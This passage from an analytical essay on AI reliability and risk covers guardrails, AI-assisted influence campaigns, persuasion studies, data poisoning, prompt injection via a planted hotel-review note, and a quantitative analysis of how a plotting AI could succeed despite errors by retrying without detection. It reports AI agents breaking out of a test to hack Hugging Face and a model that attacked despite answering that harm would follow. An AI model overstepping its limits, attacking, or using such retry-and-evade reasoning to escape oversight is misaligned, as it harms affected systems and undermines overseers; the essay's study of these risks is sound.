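Suppose an agent proposes to switch off a piece of software. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the software is redundant and the chance of harm is 1%. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that a hospital depends on it and the chance of harm is 60%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%, so the guardrail blocks the action if its limit is 5%. A system that treated the more likely theory as certain would estimate the risk at 1% and allow the action. The guardrail therefore depends on good calibration and on accounting for unlikely theories, both of which are part of epistemic reliability.

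An accurate system can still have bad goals, and a scheming system would benefit from an accurate picture of the world as much as any other. Mythos 5, for example, often answered correctly that an attack would cause harm and then attacked, so accuracy alone would not have stopped it.

Bengio's proposal is meant to meet this objection by removing the system's goals as well as improving its accuracy. It therefore depends on the further assumption that training a system only to explain and predict will not produce hidden goals. Even if that assumption holds, someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve some aim and then carrying out the answer. A guardrail also works only on systems whose operators install and obey it.

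The gap between Mythos 5's answer about harm and its actions nevertheless suggests how such a guardrail could help. The answer had no effect on the agent's conduct because nothing connected the two. If a separate system had asked the question and had the power to block the action, a true answer might have been enough to prevent the attack. That system would still have to give a true answer, even if the agent had given it a persuasive but false account of what it was doing.

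## Misuse, and whether unreliability holds other dangers back

When someone lies with the help of an AI system, the system may be working exactly as its developer intended. Suppose a leaflet falsely claims that a town's tap water contains dangerous amounts of lead. An AI system could have helped to spread the claim in three ways:

- *A deliberate lie*: a campaigner knows that the water is clean and has a chatbot write the leaflet anyway.
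- *An error passed on in good faith*: a resident asks a chatbot about the water, gets a wrong answer and prints it to warn the neighbours.
- *A by-product of training*: a company that sells water filters trains a chatbot to change people's minds, and the chatbot starts making false claims about lead although nobody told it to.

A more accurate chatbot would have protected the resident but not stopped the campaigner, who might even have got a better leaflet from it, with correct chemistry and a plausible account of the local pipes. The filter company would have to change what its training rewards.

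### A campaign that needed no error

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian influence campaign in Latin America that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark". The operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local people did much of the center's research, apparently without knowing who employed them. The operators also had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

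The most far-reaching episode began in Peru. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

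The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a small part of their work. Some of the reports were dishonest. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* says the operators asked OpenAI's models to help find events they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. OpenAI nevertheless gave the campaign the second-highest rating on an impact scale, the highest it had given any operation it had disrupted.

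The campaign did not depend on ChatGPT getting any fact wrong, so greater accuracy would not have prevented it. The operators used the software to save time in deceiving people, some of whom passed the deception on in good faith. Finding and banning the accounts did at least cut off the operators' access. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the operators caught. He thought AI had been more valuable to a separate Iranian campaign, which placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines, because it made the writing authentic enough for real outlets to publish.

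### How rewarding persuasion produces falsehoods

The filter company's case is hypothetical, but researchers have produced the same effect in experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three studies with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, in which 19 language models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model for nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion afterwards between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

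The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made. A model with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and on a sample its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims scored above 50, which counted as accurate.

The researchers put eight different strategies in the models' instructions. Concentrating on facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

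Changes in training had related effects, measured here in percentage points:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing, from at least 12 draft replies, the one predicted to persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people (Llama models) | +0.3, not statistically significant | +4.9 |

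Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The conflict came from particular methods of making a model more persuasive.

The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, but once the researchers accounted for that number, false claims had no detectable additional effect. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that the models were persuasive because they supplied a lot of information, and that accuracy suffered as a side effect. A model that has to keep producing claims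 will probably run out of facts it can state reliably and start producing claims that are less likely to be true.

The side effect is large when a system is made as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition (5.6 claims, 16% inaccurate).

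A propagandist who wants to change minds by any means could get falsehoods from an AI model without asking for them, and so could a charity that wants to persuade people honestly. Banning users who request lies would stop neither. Unlike the propagandist, the charity would want to remove the false claims once somebody pointed them out. If falsehoods really add nothing to persuasion, both would lose little persuasive power by insisting on accuracy. Accuracy could even help the propagandist, because a misleading argument made only of true statements would be harder to refute.

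The effects were fairly durable, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining a month later. But the participants were paid, and unpaid people may not choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to today's systems. Hackenburg and colleagues expected AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it has since been more persuasive than experts.

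### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

An attacker can harm a system without being its user, through *data poisoning*, which means putting false or specially written material into the text from which a model learns. A falsehood repeated on many pages can then look like a well-attested fact. Obscure subjects are probably the easiest targets, because few true statements exist to outweigh the false ones. Poisoning can also teach a model to behave differently when a particular phrase appears, and tests that do not contain the phrase will not reveal this.

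In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system reads while in use. A language model receives its user's request and any web page or email it reads as one stream of text, and it has no fully dependable way to tell who wrote which part. If someone adds a note to AI agents in a hotel review, saying that the user wants the hotel booked at once, an agent asked only to compare prices may mistake the note for its user's request.

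Both attacks are misuse because somebody intends the harm, but they work by causing an error inside the system. The poisoned model is wrong about the world, and the agent reading the review is wrong about what its user wants. Web search can correct a model's outdated knowledge, but it also gives attackers another place to plant falsehoods. For example, a chatbot could cite a report from the Social Research Center without any sign of who ran the center, and the report might have contained the same claims even if the facts had been different.

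Poor grounding therefore makes some misuse easier. A system that weighed who had published a claim, and whether independent sources agreed, would be harder to fool. Protecting against planted instructions also requires limiting what an agent can do without approval. If the user must approve every hotel booking, a sentence planted in a review cannot cause a booking by itself, even if the agent believes it.

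### The argument that errors get in a plotter's way

Errors can also hinder malicious users, as when a chatbot gives a poisoner the wrong recipe. Two essays extend this point to AI takeover. Nathan Witkin's *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that systems that cannot do most office work reliably will not carry out the thousands or millions of precise, high-stakes steps needed to take over the world. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that every route to an AI takeover requires reliable AI. For example, an AI running a criminal enterprise would have to avoid being caught for months or years. An AI that pretended to be well behaved until it could seize power would have to sustain the deception and then manage without human supply chains.

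The argument has three premises:

1. A takeover or a very large attack consists of many steps.
2. A failure at almost any step stops the plan or exposes it.
3. AI systems fail often, and improve more slowly in reliability than in capability.

For the third premise, both essays rely on the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that agents often fail at tasks they have completed before. Witkin adds results from newer tests. On TaxBench, which uses real tax work, the best model was right 78% of the time on a single attempt but right five times in a row only 29% of the time. Another test withheld information that the agent needed and could get by asking. Success rates fell from about 75% to 89% with complete information to between 4% and 24% without it, because agents often failed to ask. A plotting agent would constantly lack information and could seldom ask for it openly.

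The first premise is plausible for a takeover but less so for some kinds of misuse. For example, a scammer who sends a million messages needs only a few to work. The second premise is doubtful even for long plots, because attackers can often try again.

### What changes when an attacker can retry

Witkin and Skorburg both explain how to count repeated attempts. If a model succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding all four times. The 41% matters to someone who needs a correct tax return every year, while the 99.8% matters to someone trying to break into a computer, who needs only one success.

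An agent too inconsistent for ordinary work can still be useful to an attacker, who can retry until one attempt succeeds. The 29% rate of success on all five TaxBench attempts is what independent failures would give at a 78% success rate per attempt (0.78⁵ ≈ 29%). If the failures were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed 99.95% of the time. Retrying helps less when a model keeps failing at the same tasks. In a test of banking support, the best model succeeded on 37% of single attempts and on all four attempts about 21% of the time. Independent failures would have given only 2%, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

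Retrying also carries a risk, because a failed attempt may alert somebody. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of exposing the plot and ending it. The plotter otherwise tries again. The step can end only in success or exposure, so the chance that it ends in success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

Raising this to the hundredth power gives the chance of completing a plot with 100 such steps:

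| Chance that a failure ends the plot (d) | p = 80% | p = 95% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 29% | 77% | 95% |
| 50% | 1 in 130,000 | 7% | 60% |
| 100% | 1 in 5 billion | 0.6% | 37% |

Witkin and Skorburg's argument applies to the bottom row, where any failure ends the attempt. In the top row, an agent that fails a fifth of the time will probably still succeed. Most of the protection comes from people who notice failures and respond to them. Without those people, unreliability mainly slows a plotter down.

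This model assumes that an agent knows when an attempt has failed, which favors the plotter. An agent can usually tell whether it has broken into a computer, but it is much harder to tell whether an official has become suspicious. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are often poor at distinguishing their own successes from failures. The argument that unreliability offers protection is therefore weaker for cyberattacks than for political plots. Skorburg makes the related point that AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and more slowly in social and institutional settings.

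The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this division. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI's models, trying to score well on a test of hacking skill, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems for data that would help. Unreliability did not stop them from completing an attack with several stages. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and a takeover plot would have to stay secret.

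### Agents that finish day-long tasks

The argument that unreliability holds other dangers back becomes harder to defend as AI agents complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate falls to about half. Witkin notes that this figure rose from about 2 hours to about 12 in a year, though he discounts the test for methodological reasons. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

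An agent could not complete such long tasks if every small error ruined them. With 200 steps and no chance to correct errors, even a 99% success rate per step would give only a 13% chance of finishing. Agents that finish such tasks must be making very few errors or, more probably, finding and fixing many of them. Either ability would also help an agent carry out a plot. But an agent that succeeds half the time would be a poor choice for a plot that allowed only one attempt, and success at software tasks is limited evidence that an agent could deceive people for months.

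Witkin expects unreliability to last, though he admits that nobody can be confident about this. He argues that the effective computing power available for AI has grown about 10,000-fold since 2022 without making models reliable, and that the most successful recent training methods do not carry over well from mathematics and coding to other work. He also expected the US government's suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 to make developers more cautious and possibly slow releases, but Anthropic has since released newer versions. Skorburg does not expect the gap between capability and reliability to last. He thinks the gap protects against a sudden takeover but contributes to slower kinds of harm.

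Some of the present protection against loss of control comes from the limits people place on agents because they are unreliable. Skorburg cites a study by Pan and colleagues of agents in real use, in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Their designers chose these limits because they needed dependable results. As agents improve, companies will have less reason to pay for such close supervision, and a misaligned agent would gain both the ability to carry out a long plan and the opportunity to try. Greater reliability could therefore increase the risk of loss of control even if it didn't make agents more likely to seek power.

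### A tradeoff like the one between alignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a similar problem with alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. They consider a future AGI that surpasses humans in virtually all mental abilities. If it is misaligned, it may seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, whoever controls it may use it to dominate everyone else. An AGI that ignored its operators would be of little use to a would-be dictator.

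They think the tradeoff is avoidable, since some ways of aligning AI might in principle leave the risk of misuse unchanged, but they argue that many current techniques plausibly increase it. To reduce that risk, they recommend robustness, good governance and *AI control*, meaning measures that limit what a system can do even if its goals are bad.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's dilemma concerns systems that unreliability no longer holds back. An AGI that does all intellectual work much better than people has, by definition, overcome the weaknesses that Witkin describes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider the objection that such a system might have competing habits rather than a single coherent goal. They answer that even an inconsistent system could seek power, because training keeps useful habits and gaining power is often useful.

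Reliability differs from alignment in how it affects misuse and loss of control. Making an agent more consistent helps whoever sets its goals, so it can increase both risks. Making it more honest with the people in charge works more like alignment, since it helps them keep control but also makes the agent more dependable for a malicious user. Calibration could help a doctor decide which answers to check or an attacker decide which steps to retry.

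None of this justifies keeping systems unreliable on purpose. Attackers can choose which tasks to use AI for and discard the failures, whereas a hospital or bank has to deal with every error it misses. Defenders' errors also create opportunities for attackers. In SusVibes, a programming test that Witkin describes, the best system wrote code that worked 72.6% of the time but was secure only 29% of the time. An attacker needs to find only one security hole, and someone who installs the code because it works may not know it has any.

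## Harm done by AI errors so far, and what experts expect

An AI error does harm only when somebody relies on it. A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote, for example, harms a voter only if the voter believes the answer and misses the real deadline. Most published figures are error rates from tests, in which researchers ask the questions and nobody acts on the answers. Records of actual harm are rarer. Some of the best come from the courts, where opponents and judges have a reason to check what a party has filed.

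### Invented citations in court

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions from around the world in which a party relied on material that generative AI had invented, usually citations of cases that do not exist. He includes a decision only if the court found, or at least implied, that the material was a hallucination, although he makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The list held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the company Vaquill.

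That is an increase of about five cases a day, but it does not mean that AI tools became less accurate. The count also depends on how many people use the tools, how carefully courts check citations and how quickly Charlotin finds older decisions.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Lawyers for the plaintiff in a personal injury claim against an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions it had invented, without confirming that they existed. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for the error and partly for defending it instead of correcting it.

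The usual harm is wasted time and money. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented citations cost both the court and the opposing party, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite the invented citations, because they were right on the merits.

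People without lawyers probably suffer more. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford analyzed Charlotin's list and found that people representing themselves account for most of the American cases (quoted in Simon Willison, 2025). In one early case in Maine, the court dismissed such a person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's costs. But it can be hard to tell how much an invented citation affected the outcome. An Australian court, for example, dismissed an appeal that cited fictitious authorities, but it also found no merit in the appellant's other arguments.

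The OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) classifies invented citations as AI incidents in which harm has occurred, because they mislead courts and put the outcomes of cases at risk. This is a broad notion of harm, since a court that spots a false citation has lost some time but has not reached a wrong decision.

An error rate cannot be calculated from Charlotin's list, because nobody knows how many court filings involved AI. When the list held 719 cases, Social Science Space pointed out that this was tiny beside the number of lawsuits in the United States each year, though courts had presumably missed others. Error rates can be measured in tests, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, even though these tools retrieve documents before they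 answer. Lawyers presumably catch many such errors before filing, and courts miss some of the rest, but the test and the list together are not enough to work out how many errors are caught or missed.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, is the study of recalls that Kinne cited in support of epistemic drift. In November 2024 they searched the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recall database for all 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%), an average of three recalls per affected device.

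| Cause, according to the manufacturer | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Diagnostic and measurement errors, the category closest to epistemic reliability, therefore made up 60% of the recalls. A unit is one copy of a product. Lee and colleagues did not count injuries, and a manufacturer may recall a device before it hurts anyone. The table also does not identify which part of a device was at fault, so a wrong measurement could have come from a sensor or ordinary software rather than an AI model. The study may also have missed some errors, because it excluded software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

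The share of recalls that came within a year of clearance, which Kinne also cited, was roughly double the share for all devices that reach the market by the same route. This route, called 510(k), does not require manufacturers to test a device on people first. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the others, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. This suggests that better testing would have caught some of the faults earlier, though the comparison cannot prove it. The odds were also 5.9 times as high for publicly traded companies as for private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pressed for faster launches.

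These devices are specialised products, so their recalls provide little evidence about the medical advice people get from general chatbots. Bengio and colleagues list misdiagnosis among the harms that AI has already caused. Such harm is difficult to count because a patient who follows bad advice at home may never learn that it was wrong, and there is no court ruling to record the harm.

### Answers about voting and the news

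Several groups tested chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on one of the latest tests, in which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) also covers questions about how to vote. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. For comparison with earlier tests, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) gives results from NewsGuard, which monitors false claims, and AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes a workshop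 where election officials and AI researchers graded five models' answers.

| Test | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop reported by AP, early 2024 | Inaccurate answers about elections | More than 50% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in reply to news prompts | 35% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| ISD, September 2026 | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated answers about voting | 29% |
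| IFPG, October 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated answers about how to vote | 13.9% |

The tests in the table used different questions, chatbots and definitions of an error, so their results don't show steady improvement. In ISD's test, for example, more than half of the failures were incomplete or unclear answers. NewsGuard, which repeated its own test, found that the rate of false claims had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. However, CyberScoop reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models. Tiffany Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers who study such answers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy.

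Many of the errors would not stop anyone from voting. IFPG judged that 5.9% of answers about how to vote could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. ISD's equivalent figure was 12%. In two of ISD's answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave the date of the election as 4 November, one day too late. NPR saw an example in which Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by post in Michigan that were later than the real ones. Deadlines that were too early would have been much less harmful, because a voter loses nothing by registering early.

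Averages also hide large differences between products. On questions about voting, IFPG found wrong or outdated information in one in three of Claude's answers, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG had run part of the test through an interface for software developers. IFPG said it had compared this interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot answers such questions.

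These tests counted answers, not lost votes. To estimate lost votes, researchers would need to know how many people asked such questions, believed a wrong answer, checked nothing else and would otherwise have voted.

### Whether people do better

A chatbot's error rate means little without a comparison to how well people would do with the sources they would otherwise use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield, whom NPR interviewed, said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class did as well with a traditional search engine. But on questions about how to vote, CyberScoop found that chatbots still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do.

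Medicine offers a more direct comparison between AI and people. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The company's AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials, and on 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for physicians.

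The AI's error rate was 17%, compared with 64% for physicians on the same hard cases. If this result carried over to hospitals, refusing to use the AI because it makes errors could lead to more wrong diagnoses.

The result may not carry over fully to real patients, who, unlike simulated ones, can misunderstand a question or leave before the tests come back. Generalists would also normally send many of the hardest cases to a specialist, so their score understates what a whole hospital can do. The share of correct diagnoses also does not measure whether the system signalled doubt about the 17% it got wrong, which matters a great deal to a physician deciding when to overrule it.

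Even when an error has victims, it can be unclear what to compare the harm with. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statistical formula for estimating how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. But the most plausible alternative might be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance would not cover. The formula does serious harm compared with a perfect test, but perhaps much less compared with the care these patients would otherwise get.

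### What 272 experts expect

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to find out which AI risks experts consider most serious. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

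The study divided AI risks into 24 kinds, and experts rated only the kinds they knew about. For each kind, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Experts did this once assuming "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

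The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The 7% figure comes from PPC Land, a news site that covered the study.

| Risk | What it covers | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | AI inadvertently produces or spreads falsehoods | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |
| Misalignment | AI pursues goals that conflict with human goals or values | About 17% | 9% |
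| Weapons and cyberattacks | People use AI to attack others | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI has abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |

False information is the risk closest to hallucination. Experts thought it less likely to cause a catastrophe than misuse or misalignment, yet it was among the five most severe risks overall. Its average severity was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost the same as the 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks. Level 3 covers up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses, and level 4 covers up to a million deaths or $10 billion. Experts may have expected false information to do a lot of harm below the level of catastrophe, which would explain both results.

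Two other risks in the study are relevant. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers failures to work reliably when conditions vary, many of which involve no false statement. It was not among the five most severe risks. "Loss of consensus reality" covers personalised falsehoods that leave people without a shared picture of the world, so it concerns society's knowledge more than the accuracy of any one system. Of all the experts, 21.6% put it among the three risks that worried them most, compared with 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks. For all 24 risks, the average probability of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more even with precautions.

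### How much weight the estimates can bear

The 12.8% probability of catastrophe from false information covers other severe harms as well as a million deaths. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to rate severity by the highest level that any type of harm reached. A global breakdown of truth and trust would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and so would $100 billion in losses.

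Some experts also seem to have reached high levels by adding up many small losses. One, writing about discrimination, thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year with ordinary precautions. Over five years, that would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe even without a single disaster. If others reasoned this way about false information, part of the 12.8% represents a large total of ordinary errors. This leaves open whether such errors could also combine into a single disaster.

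The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and that specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are hard to compare with the survey's figures because they use a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million.

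The order of the risks is also uncertain. The confidence intervals for false information and for weapons and cyberattacks overlap, and partly different groups of experts rated them. Of the participants, 71 claimed expertise in false information, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment. People who study a danger may be unusually worried about it, so one risk could rank above another because of who rated it. The intervals measure how much the average depends on which experts happened to take part, but not how far experts as a group might be wrong.

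The figures also cannot be combined into an overall risk, because the categories overlap and one event could belong to several of them. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against adding the figures up in this way.

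The study is better evidence of what informed people worry about, and why, than of how likely a catastrophe is. The experts answered a year ago, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before AISI's agents attacked real targets, and they might now give a higher figure for misalignment. The events of 2026 give them less obvious reason to change their figure for false information.

### No catastrophe from error alone

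Recorded harms are far smaller than those the experts were asked to imagine. Courts have ruled on more than 2,000 filings containing invented material, and manufacturers have recalled 60 AI medical devices, mostly for wrong diagnoses or measurements. As of December 2026, nobody has traced a catastrophe, as Saeri and colleagues define it, to AI error alone. The year's most serious AI incidents did far less damage, and simple error does not adequately explain them.

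The record so far is less reassuring than a similar record for plane crashes would be, because investigators can count and explain crashes. Harm from false statements is spread over many people, most of whom never report it, so the total could be large without appearing in any record. Past harm is also a poor guide to future harm if people start to rely on AI for decisions that they now make or check themselves. But many small harms, even with a large total, would still differ from a single disaster, and no recorded case shows small harms from AI errors growing into a disaster. Therefore, the claim that they could depends on an argument about how errors spread and combine.

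## The argument that errors could add up to a catastrophe

A single wrong answer from an AI system seldom does much damage, because it affects few people and someone can usually put it right. The argument that errors could nevertheless cause a catastrophe has five premises:

1. People rely on AI for decisions with serious consequences.
2. AI systems still make some errors.
3. The errors are correlated, so different systems or copies go wrong on the same cases.
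4. The checks that people put in place miss some of these errors.
5. Nobody can undo some of the results.

The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* illustrates the danger with the example of Ireland's potatoes, which seemed a perfect crop until blight struck them all. About a million people died in the famine that followed. The post argues that people will rely on AI more than on any earlier technology, so AI needs to be more reliable than any earlier technology.

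A disaster does not always require all five premises. One false warning of a nuclear attack might be enough, even if no other system made the same error. Correlation matters more when each error does moderate harm, because thousands of moderate errors are hardest to cope with when they happen at once. In either case, the other premises have to hold in the same setting. A shop's chatbot may repeat one mistake to a million customers, but the shop can refund them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover, and warns that evidence for one step does not support the rest.

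### Where people rely on AI

The first premise is only partly true. Carchidi (2026) writes in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* that language models are still largely absent from safety-critical systems, whose failure would harm people or the environment. Carchidi thinks such a system must at least give accurate outputs and always give the same output for the same input. Language models do neither dependably, and companies have mostly used them where failure does less harm.

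But AI can influence a serious decision without controlling any equipment. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a targeting system containing Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Commanders still decided what to strike, but commanders who receive more suggestions have less time to examine each one.

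### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent carries out a task with 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that it completes the task without error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the agent is 99.9% accurate per step, its chance of success is 90%. An agent that stays at 99% accuracy could also reach 90% by finding and fixing nine out of ten of its errors, because only 0.1% of its steps would then leave an error behind.

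This calculation supports the second premise, but it is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. It measures how often something goes wrong, not how much harm follows, and most failed tasks only need to be redone. It also depends on the steps failing independently of one another. If all the steps of a task succeeded or failed together, the agent would complete 99% of its tasks.

Error rates can also become very low. One commenter on the forum post notes that human drivers crash only about once in 100,000 miles, although every mile contains several hazards, and that self-driving cars have come close to this rate. So engineers can make neural networks highly reliable if they work at it long enough. The commenter adds that a car crash kills a few people at most, so the same reliability might not be enough for a system on which billions of lives depended.

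### Why testing cannot rule out rare disasters

Testing exposes common errors quickly and rare ones slowly. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect test record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail 3 times in every 10,000 uses. If people used it a million times a day, the tests could not rule out 300 failures a day.

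Aviation engineers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this only by flying would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying constantly. Engineers therefore rely on analysis and backup parts as well as tests. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This reasoning requires good knowledge of how each part fails and confidence that one failure does not make the other more likely.

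Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour or consistently complete a task correctly.

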